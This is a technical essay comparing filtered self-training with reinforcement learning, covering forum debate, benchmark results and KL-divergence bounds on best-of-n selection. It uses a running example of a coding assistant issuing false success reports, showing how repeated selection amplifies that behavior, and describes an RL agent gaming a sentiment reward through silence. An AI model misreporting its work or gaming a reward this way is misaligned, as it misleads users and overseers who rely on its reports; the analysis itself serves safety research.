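The safety argument took shape in December 2022, in the comments on Buck's (2022) AI Alignment Forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. RLHF is reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, in which a model of people's ratings supplies the reward. One commenter, davidad, argued that raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In human writing, text that sounds well reasoned is also more likely to be coherent, and a model trained to predict human writing reproduces that association. RL optimizes for whatever the raters notice, which tends to break the association, while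 filtering preserves it.

Another commenter, Erik Jenner, illustrated this with two positively correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, X and Y. Let X be a response's rating and Y its true quality, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. Responses with a given X then have an average Y of half that value. If a developer draws 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest X, its X will average 3.24 and its Y 1.62, so selecting for a high rating also raises true quality substantially.

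Training could instead change the distribution so that a typical response has an X of 3.09, the 99.9th percentile of the old distribution. If training does this by moving only the mean of X, the average Y stays at 0. The ratings are then about as high as before, but quality doesn't improve. Jenner was unsure what kind of change RLHF makes in practice, and claimed only that parameter updates can destroy correlations in a way that conditioning can't.

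### The ideal RL solution also keeps the correlation

Buck replied that RL with a KL penalty produces the base model's distribution, reweighted toward responses the overseer likes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had described this distribution as the result of a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole sequences of states, which is the form needed for agents.

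In the Gaussian example, reweighting the base distribution by exp(X/β) moves the mean of X by 1/β and the mean of Y by 0.5/β, and changes nothing else. With β = 0.32, the mean of X rises to about 3.1 and the mean of Y to about 1.55, almost exactly what selection would give. Moving both means together gives a KL divergence of 4.8 nats, compared with 6.4 for moving only the mean of X by the same amount. The KL penalty therefore favors the update that preserves the correlation.

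The two methods match only if they use the same reward. The commenter LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one adversarial sentence that the scorer mistakenly rates at 100,000. A filter that passes scores above 99 would return the bad sentence about once in 10,000 outputs. KL-regularized RL on the raw scores would need a β of more than 7,200 to keep that sentence below half of all outputs, and at that setting the best ordinary sentence would be only 1.4% more likely than the worst. But the threshold causes this difference, since RL that gave a reward of 1 to every score above 99 and 0 to the rest would be as safe as the filter.

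Korbak and colleagues separate the problem of choosing a target distribution from that of approximating it, which developers can do by training or by sampling. Filtering is the simplest sampling method. They attribute the benefit to minimizing divergence from the target rather than to maximizing reward. Maximizing reward alone makes a model collapse onto a few top-scoring responses, while some non-RL methods that minimize a divergence achieve comparable results. One of these methods puts the target first in the KL divergence, as fine-tuning on filtered outputs does. Korbak and colleagues say that this method is not equivalent to RL because it averages over responses from the target rather than the model's own. By that test, filtered self-training stops being RL once the model has moved away from the policy that produced its data.

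### Where real training falls short of the ideal

The reply describes an optimum, and real RL runs may not reach it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches the Bayesian update only as it converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. Davidad worried that a model might collapse onto high-scoring responses before the penalty had much effect.

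The model may also be unable to represent the optimum. Sam Marks gave an example, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, in which three components of a model compete for control of its output. Component A aims at text that is both true and persuasive, B at text that is true, and C at text that is persuasive. The model mixes their contributions a, b and c using weights that add up to 1:

truth = w_A · a + w_B · b

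persuasiveness = w_A · a + w_C · c

Suppose a and b average 1, c averages 2, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the weights start out equal. The average response scores 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Responses that reach 2 for persuasiveness have an average truth score of 1.17, and about one draw in 59 is at least that persuasive. RL that can adjust only the weights would put all the weight on C, which also gives an average persuasiveness of 2 but a truth score of 0.

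Paul Christiano replied that this happens only because the model can't produce the filtered distribution, and that with a KL penalty this limit is the only source of the mismatch. Marks agreed that the model's limited expressiveness was part of the explanation and gave the example little weight. Best-of-n also has problems when developers use it to optimize heavily, and the three components don't explain these problems.

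Fine-tuning on the filtered responses would face the same limit as RL because both work by changing parameters, and the limit depends mainly on what training can change. No setting of the three weights gives an average truth score above 1, so fine-tuning could not reproduce the filter's 1.17. In the Gaussian example, if training could move only the mean of X, fine-tuning on the selected pairs would leave the average Y at 0, just as RL would.

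Fine-tuning has some protection that unpenalized RL lacks. If all the weight were on C, every response would have a truth score of exactly 0, so the model would give the filtered responses zero probability and the loss would be infinite. Fine-tuning would therefore have to compromise among the three components. Its loss depends on everything in the examples, including features the filter never checked, whereas the reward depends only on what the filter measures.

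The argument holds in full only when a developer selects among a model's samples without then training on them. Drawing 1,000 responses and releasing the best one leaves the model unchanged, so the correlations inside it stay intact. But the coding assistant would need 10,000 draws on average to produce each false report. A researcher who fine-tunes on the collected reports to avoid this repeated sampling also gives up the guarantee that false reports will still follow crashes.

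The debate produced little data. Buck cited an experiment in which Gao and colleagues compared a learned reward with a "gold" score standing in for true quality. They found a similar relationship between the two under best-of-n and RL. LawrenceC added that the RL policy had a much larger KL divergence from the base model at the same learned reward. Davidad objected that the gold score was a proxy for what careful people would conclude with unlimited time. The experiment is some evidence against a large safety advantage for filtering, at least at the levels of selection tested.

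### Head-to-head comparisons

The performance argument starts from how a round works in practice. The developer throws away the failed responses, takes many gradient steps on data from an older version of the model, and has only a finite number of successes to learn from.

Expert iteration, the simpler method, still did better in early results. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In each round of expert iteration, they drew 96 solutions per question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 48% of test questions correctly and the 13-billion-parameter model 53%, compared with 46% and 51% for the best version of PPO. Expert iteration needed at most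 about a million samples, roughly as many as PPO. Havrilla and colleagues attributed the result partly to the models hardly exploring beyond the kinds of solutions they could already produce during RL, which left little room for PPO's greater sophistication to help.

A comparison a year later, with GRPO as the main RL algorithm, gave different results. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used 1,024 problems per iteration from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. RAFT is repeated self-training on the model's own outputs, filtered here by a yes-or-no check of the answer. RAFT and GRPO both drew four responses per problem from the latest model. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, gave +1 to correct answers and −1 to wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy (%) on three mathematics benchmarks.

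| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT corrected for stale data | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

The correction weights each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and stops reinforcing a token once that probability has risen past a limit. It closed 3.8 points of the 4-point gap between RAFT and GRPO on the Qwen model, and 1.7 of 2.5 points on the Llama model. Training on stale samples therefore seems to have hurt RAFT more than leaving out failed ones did. Reweighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

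Other results are much less favorable to filtering. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with a single round of filtered self-training on puzzles that ask for a count, sum or similar quantity after a series of operations on a range of integers. Both methods trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same problems, with the same answer checker. On two sets of 100 problems, each method also used 19,200 sampled responses. Filtered training drew all of its responses from the base model at the start, while GRPO drew 64 at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of filtered training but only a single published recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain filtered training's weaker results.

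When choosing the most probable token at every step, the base model solved 67.3% of the test problems. After one round of filtered training, the score was between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the training problems, and GRPO reached between 74.3% and 78.8%. With random sampling, one round of filtering raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, but a control run that rewarded any explicit answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Much of what filtered training taught the model may have been how to finish with an explicit answer.

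Most of GRPO's advantage came from hard problems, perhaps because few of the passing responses used for filtered training came from them. In the mixed-difficulty set, hard problems made up about a third of the prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 passing responses. On the hard test problems, filtered training scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, no real improvement on the base model's 29.0%, while GRPO scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of responses per problem might have narrowed the gap.

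Chaudhry also ran three rounds, sampling from the latest model each time. On 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved, this raised the score from 66.9% to 70.1%, compared with 77.8% for GRPO. The extra rounds closed about 30% of the gap, but the gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which the same model's score could vary between machines. GRPO still differed in several ways at once, as it used 300 rounds of sampling, a higher learning rate and more responses on these problems, and also trained on failures.

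Xiong and colleagues' RAFT sampled again at every iteration and used a huge pool of problems, which is probably why it came so much closer to GRPO. Chaudhry's experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one model, but it is the better guide to the common practice of collecting filtered outputs once from a small set of prompts and training on them for several passes.

### What failed responses contribute

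GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the group provides no training signal.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the two kinds of signal separately. Reinforcing only correct responses improved accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Penalizing only wrong responses improved both. According to the paper, lowering the probability of a wrong response frees probability for other responses, and it is divided among them according to how likely each already was. Penalizing wrong responses therefore works well when the model already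 has a decent chance of success. It would have almost no effect on the coding assistant, because only about one part in 10,000 of the freed probability would go to false reports.

Xiong and colleagues also found that training on some failures does harm. Plain REINFORCE improved most when they removed problems on which every response was wrong, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. They concluded that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring those problems. Failures still seemed useful when other responses to the same problem were correct. The corrected RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but its responses quickly became less varied, its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it.

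Training on failed responses becomes riskier as the data go stale. When every batch is fresh, a response that the model has learned to avoid rarely comes up again, so training pushes its probability down less and less. In a fixed dataset, the response comes up on every pass. Le Roux and colleagues show that the training objective then has no upper limit, because it keeps increasing as the probability of a failed response approaches zero, and that this eventually ruins the model. Discarding failures removes the problem, which is a good reason to do so when taking many training steps on the same set of samples.

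A baseline also changes the expected update once the data is stale. A positive baseline pushes the model away from the policy that generated the responses, and a negative one pulls it toward that policy. Le Roux and colleagues' remedy trains on successes as SFT does, but gives a failure less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on increasingly stale data, plain REINFORCE got worse and PPO stopped improving, while their method kept improving.

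*NFT* (2025), short for Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, introduces a supervised method that trains on failures as well as successes. The method substantially outperformed supervised training on successes alone and performed about as well as GRPO. The paper also proves that NFT and GRPO are equivalent when every update uses fresh samples. Discarding failures therefore explains some of the performance gap between training on successes alone and GRPO, but a supervised method can use failures too.

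### Why fresh samples help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why sampling from the model being trained, the policy, should help. They compare two ways of using a fixed set of human preferences. An offline method trains the policy directly on the preferences. An online method first trains a reward model on the preferences, then uses it to score new samples from the policy. Neither the reward model nor the samples it scores can contain more information about people's preferences than the original data. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express equivalent functions and training finds the optimum.

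Their experiments nevertheless favored the online method. They trained models to summarize posts with both methods, using the same optimizer and number of steps. The online version drew 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. They then tested several explanations for its advantage. Nearly tripling the online training set by adding prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make the optimization easier. Online training also continued to help when all the preference data came from a single model, so a wider range of data for the reward model doesn't fully explain the advantage.

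The explanation that held up best is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from fewer examples, and the RL step then needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In support of this, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

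This helps explain why a developer would want a filter, but not why GRPO beats filtered self-training. In Chaudhry's experiment, both methods used the same program to check answers, so both benefited from easy verification. The point about information doesn't apply here either, because a program that checks a new answer against the correct one adds information that wasn't in the earlier samples, whereas a learned reward model can only extrapolate from the preferences it was trained on.

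### One gradient step per round

The data become staler the more gradient steps the developer takes before sampling again. With a single step per round, every response comes from the current model, so the match with the policy gradient holds throughout training. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats methods like RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. On this view, staleness is a difference of degree, and a developer can reduce it by sampling more often, as far as the available compute allows.

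Shorter rounds don't remove the noise from finite sampling. On a prompt that the model passes 99% of the time, it has little left to learn from successes. Their average effect is close to zero, but each batch still reinforces whichever successes it happens to contain. Subtracting a baseline of 0.99 shrinks this reinforcement a hundredfold, so failures are informative here mainly because they are rare.

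The methods can also give prompts different weights. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that rejection sampling maximizes something close to the logarithm of the pass rate p, averaged over prompts, while GRPO maximizes something close to arcsin(√p). The slopes of these functions show how much each method values the same small increase in pass rate:

| Pass rate on the prompt | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Rejection sampling, prompt by prompt |
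|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.01 |

Filtering prompt by prompt thus favors rare successes even more than GRPO does, although in Tajwar and colleagues' expansion the number of draws limits this effect. Chaudhry, however, pooled all the passing responses, which cancels the extra weight at the first step. Relative to problems with a 50% pass rate, GRPO therefore gave problems with a 1% pass rate about five times as much weight as filtered training did. This may explain some of GRPO's advantage on the hard problems.

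## How far one round can move the model

A round of filtered self-training can only choose among responses that the model has already written, so the number of draws limits how different the selection can be. For best-of-n, the limit is

KL(best-of-n‖base) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 8.21 for n = 10,000. Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* used the formula to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. On tasks such as summarization, RL could typically move a model about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to move it as far.

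OpenAI gave the formula as an equality, and many later papers did the same. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For a rare behavior, the true value is far below that bound.

### The largest of n random numbers

If no two responses to a prompt have the same score, we can lay out all the possible responses along the interval from 0 to 1, from the lowest score to the highest, and give each one a segment as long as its probability under the base model. Drawing a response is then the same as picking a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and taking the response whose segment it lands in. Drawing n responses means picking n random numbers, and because the segments are in order of score, the largest number gives the best of the n responses.

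Call the largest number v. It is below some threshold t only if all n numbers are, which happens with probability tⁿ. The density of v is therefore n·vⁿ⁻¹, while the density of a single random number is 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is the average of ln(n·vⁿ⁻¹), or

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln v)

For a single random number u, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The smallest of n such values has mean 1/n. It comes from the largest number, v, so ln v averages −1/n. Substituting this gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

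OpenAI's intuition for the result is that best-of-n is roughly like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. Taking exactly the top sixteenth would give a KL divergence from the original model of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The divergence for best-of-16 is almost a nat lower because its winner comes from the top sixteenth only 64% of the time.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation compares two random numbers, but the developer keeps only the text. Numbers in the same segment give the same response, so part of the difference between the two being compared doesn't affect what the developer collects.

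Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can give only two answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a distribution that always gives the higher-scoring answer, whose divergence from the original model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The true divergence never exceeds this, while the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing.

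The general proof uses the same picture. If a response occupies the segment from a to b, best-of-n selects it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Its original probability, b − a, is therefore multiplied by the average of n·vⁿ⁻¹ over the segment. Replacing a varying ratio with its average cannot increase a KL divergence, because x ln x is convex. Summing over the segments gives the bound.

The formula is nearly exact when the n draws almost never repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws, or 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the gap for n = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats. For n = 10,000, that limit would have to be one in ten billion to guarantee a gap of at most 0.02 nats.

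Long free-form answers often meet such conditions, so Gui and colleagues treat the formula as almost exact. Short factual answers don't meet them, and Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20 when they gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" Studies that plotted reward against the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n had moved the model, which made the method look somewhat worse than it is.

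A yes-or-no filter breaks the assumption of distinct scores, because it gives every passing response the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the bound to such cases. The extension requires best-of-n to keep the base model's proportions among responses with the same score, which breaking ties at random achieves. The proof writes the score as an increasing function of an exponential random variable and then applies the data processing inequality. Under this inequality, putting two random variables through the same function, or the same random process, can't raise the KL divergence between them. A developer who breaks ties by taking the shortest response is in effect using a finer score, and the bound holds for that score too.

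### No response becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws. The chance of this is at most n times the response's probability under the base model, so selection can multiply that probability by at most n. The same limit holds for any group of responses, such as all false reports, and for any rule that picks one of the n draws.

For rare behaviors, this cap is much more informative than the KL bound. With n = 16, the KL bound of 1.84 nats allows a false-report rate of 26%, while the cap is 0.16%, and best-of-16 almost reaches it. Under the cap, n must be at least 5,000 for half the selected responses to contain a false report. The n actually needed is about 6,930, because some batches contain several false reports and the developer keeps only one response per batch.

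The cap also limits how much selection can amplify a filter's mistakes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the cap to show that a scorer's error rate on pairwise comparisons rises at most n-fold under best-of-n.

If every ratio is at most n, the KL divergence is at most ln n, so the formula improves on the cap by just under one nat. A softer choice can lower the limit further. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study soft best-of-n, where β sets how strongly the random pick favors high rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

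KL(soft best-of-n‖base) ≤ ln [n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−1/β))]

At β = 1, the bound is 0.90 nats for n = 16 and stays below 1 nat however many responses the developer draws. As β approaches 0, the selection becomes ordinary best-of-n and the bound rises to ln n.

### What the false report costs

With a yes-or-no filter and random tie-breaking, best-of-n changes only the balance between passing and failing responses. The true divergence therefore needs only two outcomes, as with the coin. At n = 10,000, 63% of the selected responses contain a false report, and

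KL = 0.632 ln(0.632/0.0001) + 0.368 ln(0.368/0.9999) ≈ 5.2 nats

The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| n | Formula (nats) | Selected responses with a false report | True divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 99.995% | 9.2 |

Best-of-16 hardly moves the distribution at all, because almost every batch of 16 contains no false report.

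A filter that gives scores behaves differently. Beirami and colleagues plot an example with five possible outputs, in which the best one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off early, near 1.4 nats, once the filter almost always selects the best of the four common outputs. It rises again only when the number of samples, n, approaches 10,000. If a developer looked for false reports with a scorer that also gave partial credit for something like a confident tone, the early divergence would come from selecting for confidence.

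Rejection sampling shifts the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of ln(1/ε), or 9.21 nats. Drawing more responses supplies more examples without shifting their distribution any further. A developer who doesn't know ε can estimate the divergence by sampling until a response passes. If the first pass comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), which Beirami and colleagues show averages exactly ln(1/ε).

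With a scored filter, keeping any response from the top 16% and keeping the best of 16 both move the model 1.84 nats of KL divergence from the base model. The top-16% rule takes about 6 draws on average instead of 16, but its kept response beats a random base response slightly less often, 92% of the time compared with 94% for best-of-16.

Could some other method make false reports common at a lower cost? Suppose a model gives them at a rate q. Sorting its responses into two groups, false reports and everything else, can't raise the KL divergence, by the data processing inequality. Hence, for any model,

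KL(model‖base) ≥ q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − ε)]

The minimum is 0.04 nats for q = 1%, 0.60 for 10%, 3.91 for 50%, 7.96 for 90% and 9.21 for 100%. If the behavior started at one in a million, reaching 50% would require at least 6.2 nats. These minimums apply to RL, fine-tuning and a change of prompt. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the same step to argue that a vendor's limit on how far a model's outputs may drift also limits how far a customer can shift the decisions the model recommends.

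A method reaches the minimum KL divergence only if it keeps the proportions of responses within each group unchanged. Best-of-6,930 with random tie-breaking does this, so it reaches 50% with about the smallest possible divergence. A model that instead repeated one stock false report half the time would diverge further from the base model. If the base model produced that exact text once in a billion responses, the divergence would be about 9.7 nats.

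### What the bound does not cover

All these limits on selection apply to the distribution the training examples come from. The trained network's own distribution may differ from it, and may fall short of it, as it did in Gui and colleagues' experiments.

Training may also move the model much further. Suppose the filter keeps ten false reports, each 500 tokens long, and the base model gave each token a probability of 0.8, so that each report had a probability of about e⁻¹¹². A network that memorized the ten and produced nothing else would be about 109 nats from the base model, even though a network could produce only false reports and be just 9.2 nats away. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) similarly contrasts selection, where a fixed number of draws limits the divergence, with weight updates, which can make extremely unlikely behavior practically accessible.

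The best-of-n bound holds for each prompt separately, and therefore for any average over the sampled prompts. It does not limit how the trained network responds to other prompts. If the researcher sampled only Python tasks, the assistant's reports on a database migration could change by any amount.

The bound also doesn't apply when a developer discards prompts. In the earlier example of 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the best-of-100 selection is at most 3.6 nats from the base model. Rejection sampling keeps about 10 of the 100,000 responses, rather than one out of every 100, so its selection is 9.2 nats away.

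The bound also applies only to a single choice per response. Some developers select block by block, drawing several continuations, keeping the best and drawing again from there. The divergences from each choice add up, so ten choices among 16 continuations could move the output by as much as 18.4 nats. According to Beirami and colleagues, block-by-block selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an n about ten times smaller. Divergences from repeated rounds of training can also add up.

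Finally, the bound limits only one direction of KL divergence, the one with the selected responses first. For the other direction, Mroueh proves that

KL(base‖best-of-n) ≤ n − 1 − ln n

The KL divergence from the base model to the best-of-n distribution, KL(base ‖ best-of-n), is the average of −ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It is 12.2 nats for n = 16, 992 for n = 1,000 and 9,990 for n = 10,000. These values are large because best-of-n almost eliminates responses with ordinary scores. With continuous scores, best-of-16 makes a response at the median about 2,000 times less likely. Its divergence in the opposite direction is only 1.84 nats, even though it nearly eliminates much of what the base model usually writes, which matters for forgetting.

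For the false report, this second divergence, KL(base‖best-of-n), is only 1.0 nat, much smaller than the bound, because best-of-10,000 with random tie-breaking still returns ordinary responses 37% of the time. Under rejection sampling, the divergence is infinite.

### Why a few nats can be a large change in conduct

A KL divergence of 3.91 nats can change what a long response reports, even though it averages only 0.008 nats per token over 500 tokens and most tokens might not change noticeably. A few words can commit the response to a false report, and the rest of the text then follows with little further divergence.

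Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They used RL to train an agent to play a teacher in a chat, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the replies of a student played by the language model Mixtral. The agent started from Mixtral's distribution and had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence scored reasonably well. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget on the same switch to silence, with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a separate model, rated Mixtral the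 better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget lowered the divergence per token, but empty messages remained about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the amount per token. The experiment shows how much a model's behavior can change with about the same number of nats as rejection sampling uses for the false report. Because it used RL, it doesn't show that filtering would select empty messages.

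The effect of a few nats depends on how common the behavior already is. Mroueh also bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the rate of any behavior. For best-of-16, the limit is 78 percentage points. A behavior that appears in 17% of the base model's responses can rise by that much, to 95%, if the filter always ranks responses with that behavior first. The same procedure raises the rate of the false report from 0.01% to 0.16%.

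Two models can also diverge equally from the original model but change in different ways. Gui and colleagues compared several training methods and found large differences in response length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. Some models with about the same win rate as theirs wrote responses nearly twice as long as before training.

Even a tiny divergence can matter if the behavior is harmful enough. Raising the rate of a destructive action from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.006 nats, because KL divergence weights each change by how often the new model shows the behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result for RL with a KL penalty: if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough, some policies get arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the base model. The n-fold cap protects against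 rare harms better than a KL limit does, since best-of-16 can't raise the rate of a one-in-a-million action above 16 in a million. But the cap applies to the selected responses, and a model fine-tuned on them may not stay within it.

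## What repeated rounds do to a rare behavior

Keeping the best of n responses makes a behavior at most n times as common, but a developer who trains on the selected responses can sample from the new model and select again. Suppose for now that after each round of training, the model exactly reproduces the distribution of selected responses. A behavior can then become about n times as common each round while it is still rare.

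Under this assumption, repeating rejection sampling is pointless because a perfectly trained model would pass the filter every time after one round, but repetition matters a great deal for best-of-n.

### Rounds of best-of-n multiply

After one round, each response from the model is distributed like the best of n responses from the base model. The best of n such responses is therefore the best of n² base-model responses, and k rounds of best-of-n give the same distribution as one round of best-of-nᵏ. Sessa and colleagues state this rule, and Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, build a theory of repeated best-of-n that covers it. With a yes-or-no filter, the selected response fails only if all n responses fail. Each round therefore raises the failure rate to the nth power, and after k rounds

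pass rate = 1 − (1 − ε)^(nᵏ)

For the false report, with ε = 0.0001, n = 16 and ties broken at random, this gives:

| Round | Equivalent single round | Rate of false reports | KL bound (nats) | True divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-16 | 0.16% | 1.84 | 0.003 |
| 2 | best-of-256 | 2.5% | 4.55 | 0.11 |
| 3 | best-of-4,096 | 34% | 7.32 | 2.5 |
| 4 | best-of-65,536 | 99.9% | 10.09 | 9.2 |

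Four rounds use 64 samples per prompt, while a single round with the same result would use 65,536.

After the first round, the KL bound grows by about ln n per round, which is 2.77 nats here, even though each round can move the model at most 1.84 nats from its predecessor. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the base model can exceed the sum of the steps. A developer who compared each model only with the previous one would underestimate the total. The true divergence is also a poor early warning in this example. After two rounds it is only 0.11 nats, but the behavior is already 250 times as common as at the start.

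A smaller n takes fewer samples but more training runs to reach the same result. Sixteen rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-65,536 with 32 samples per prompt, while two rounds of best-of-256 would take 512. Sessa and colleagues use a small n in their training method, which repeatedly imitates the better of two responses from a model that they update as training proceeds. On a summarization task, they compared repeated rounds at n = 2 and n = 4 with single targets of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. Reward stopped improving early in the single-target runs, and earliest for the smallest n. It kept rising in the repeated runs, which reached about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence. This supports the composition rule for a scored filter, though the filter could select among summaries from the start, whereas it would often have nothing to select if most batches didn't contain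 the behavior.

The calculation also assumes the same base rate on every prompt. If the assistant instead gives false reports 1% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, the overall rate still starts at 0.01%, but it rises to 0.15%, then 0.92%, then 1%, and stays there. The other 99 prompts produce no false reports to select. For the behavior to spread further, the network would have to generalize from one kind of prompt to another, but the calculation rules this out by assuming that the network perfectly imitates the outputs kept for each prompt.

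### Soft selection and where it ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze a gentler kind of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is an image generator that offers users several pictures. Users pick one, and the generator's successors train on the picks. The paper models each pick as soft best-of-n with β = 1, a random choice that favors higher rewards.

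In the limit of large n, one round multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales. After t rounds, the factor is exp(t · reward), which gives the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective with β = 1/t. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. If a false report receives a reward of 1 and everything else receives 0, the odds of a false report rise by a factor of 2.7 per round. Its probability reaches 1.5% after five rounds and 69% after ten, matching the KL-regularized solution at β = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

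With 16 samples instead of an unlimited number, the factor for a rare behavior is 2.45, and with two samples it is 1.46. All these factors are far below the 16 from ordinary best-of-16, because a soft choice often doesn't select the one false report in a batch. Scaling up the rewards makes the choice sharper and the growth faster.

Ferbach and colleagues also bound the gain from each round. Write w for exp(reward). In any batch, the average w of the selected output exceeds the plain average by

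(sum over pairs of outputs of their squared difference in w) / (n · sum of w)

Averaging this over batches shows that each round raises the expected w by at least

(n − 1)/n · variance of w / maximum of w

A round of training gains nothing when every output has the same reward. With a yes-or-no filter, the variance of the reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so progress is slow when p is near 0 or 1. In the limit of many samples, a round adds 0.017 percentage points to a behavior at 0.01%, 23 points to one at 50%, and 0.6 points to one at 99%. If the behavior starts out rare, a developer who watched only the first few rounds could easily conclude that the training had no effect.

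In the long run, the process converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the base model could already produce, in their original proportions. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The reward never changes.
- Each round has unlimited data, and the model can represent any distribution.
- The reward has a maximum, and the base model has some probability of producing outputs arbitrarily close to it.
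- For convergence in KL divergence, the base model must also have a positive probability of reaching the maximum exactly.

For a yes-or-no filter, the last two conditions require only that ε is above zero, and the limit is the base distribution conditioned on passing. Repeated soft selection therefore converges to the same distribution that one perfect round of rejection sampling would produce. With a reward model, a single text probably has the highest score among all possible responses to a prompt. The theorem then predicts that the fine-tuned model will end up repeating that text, whether or not it is a good answer.

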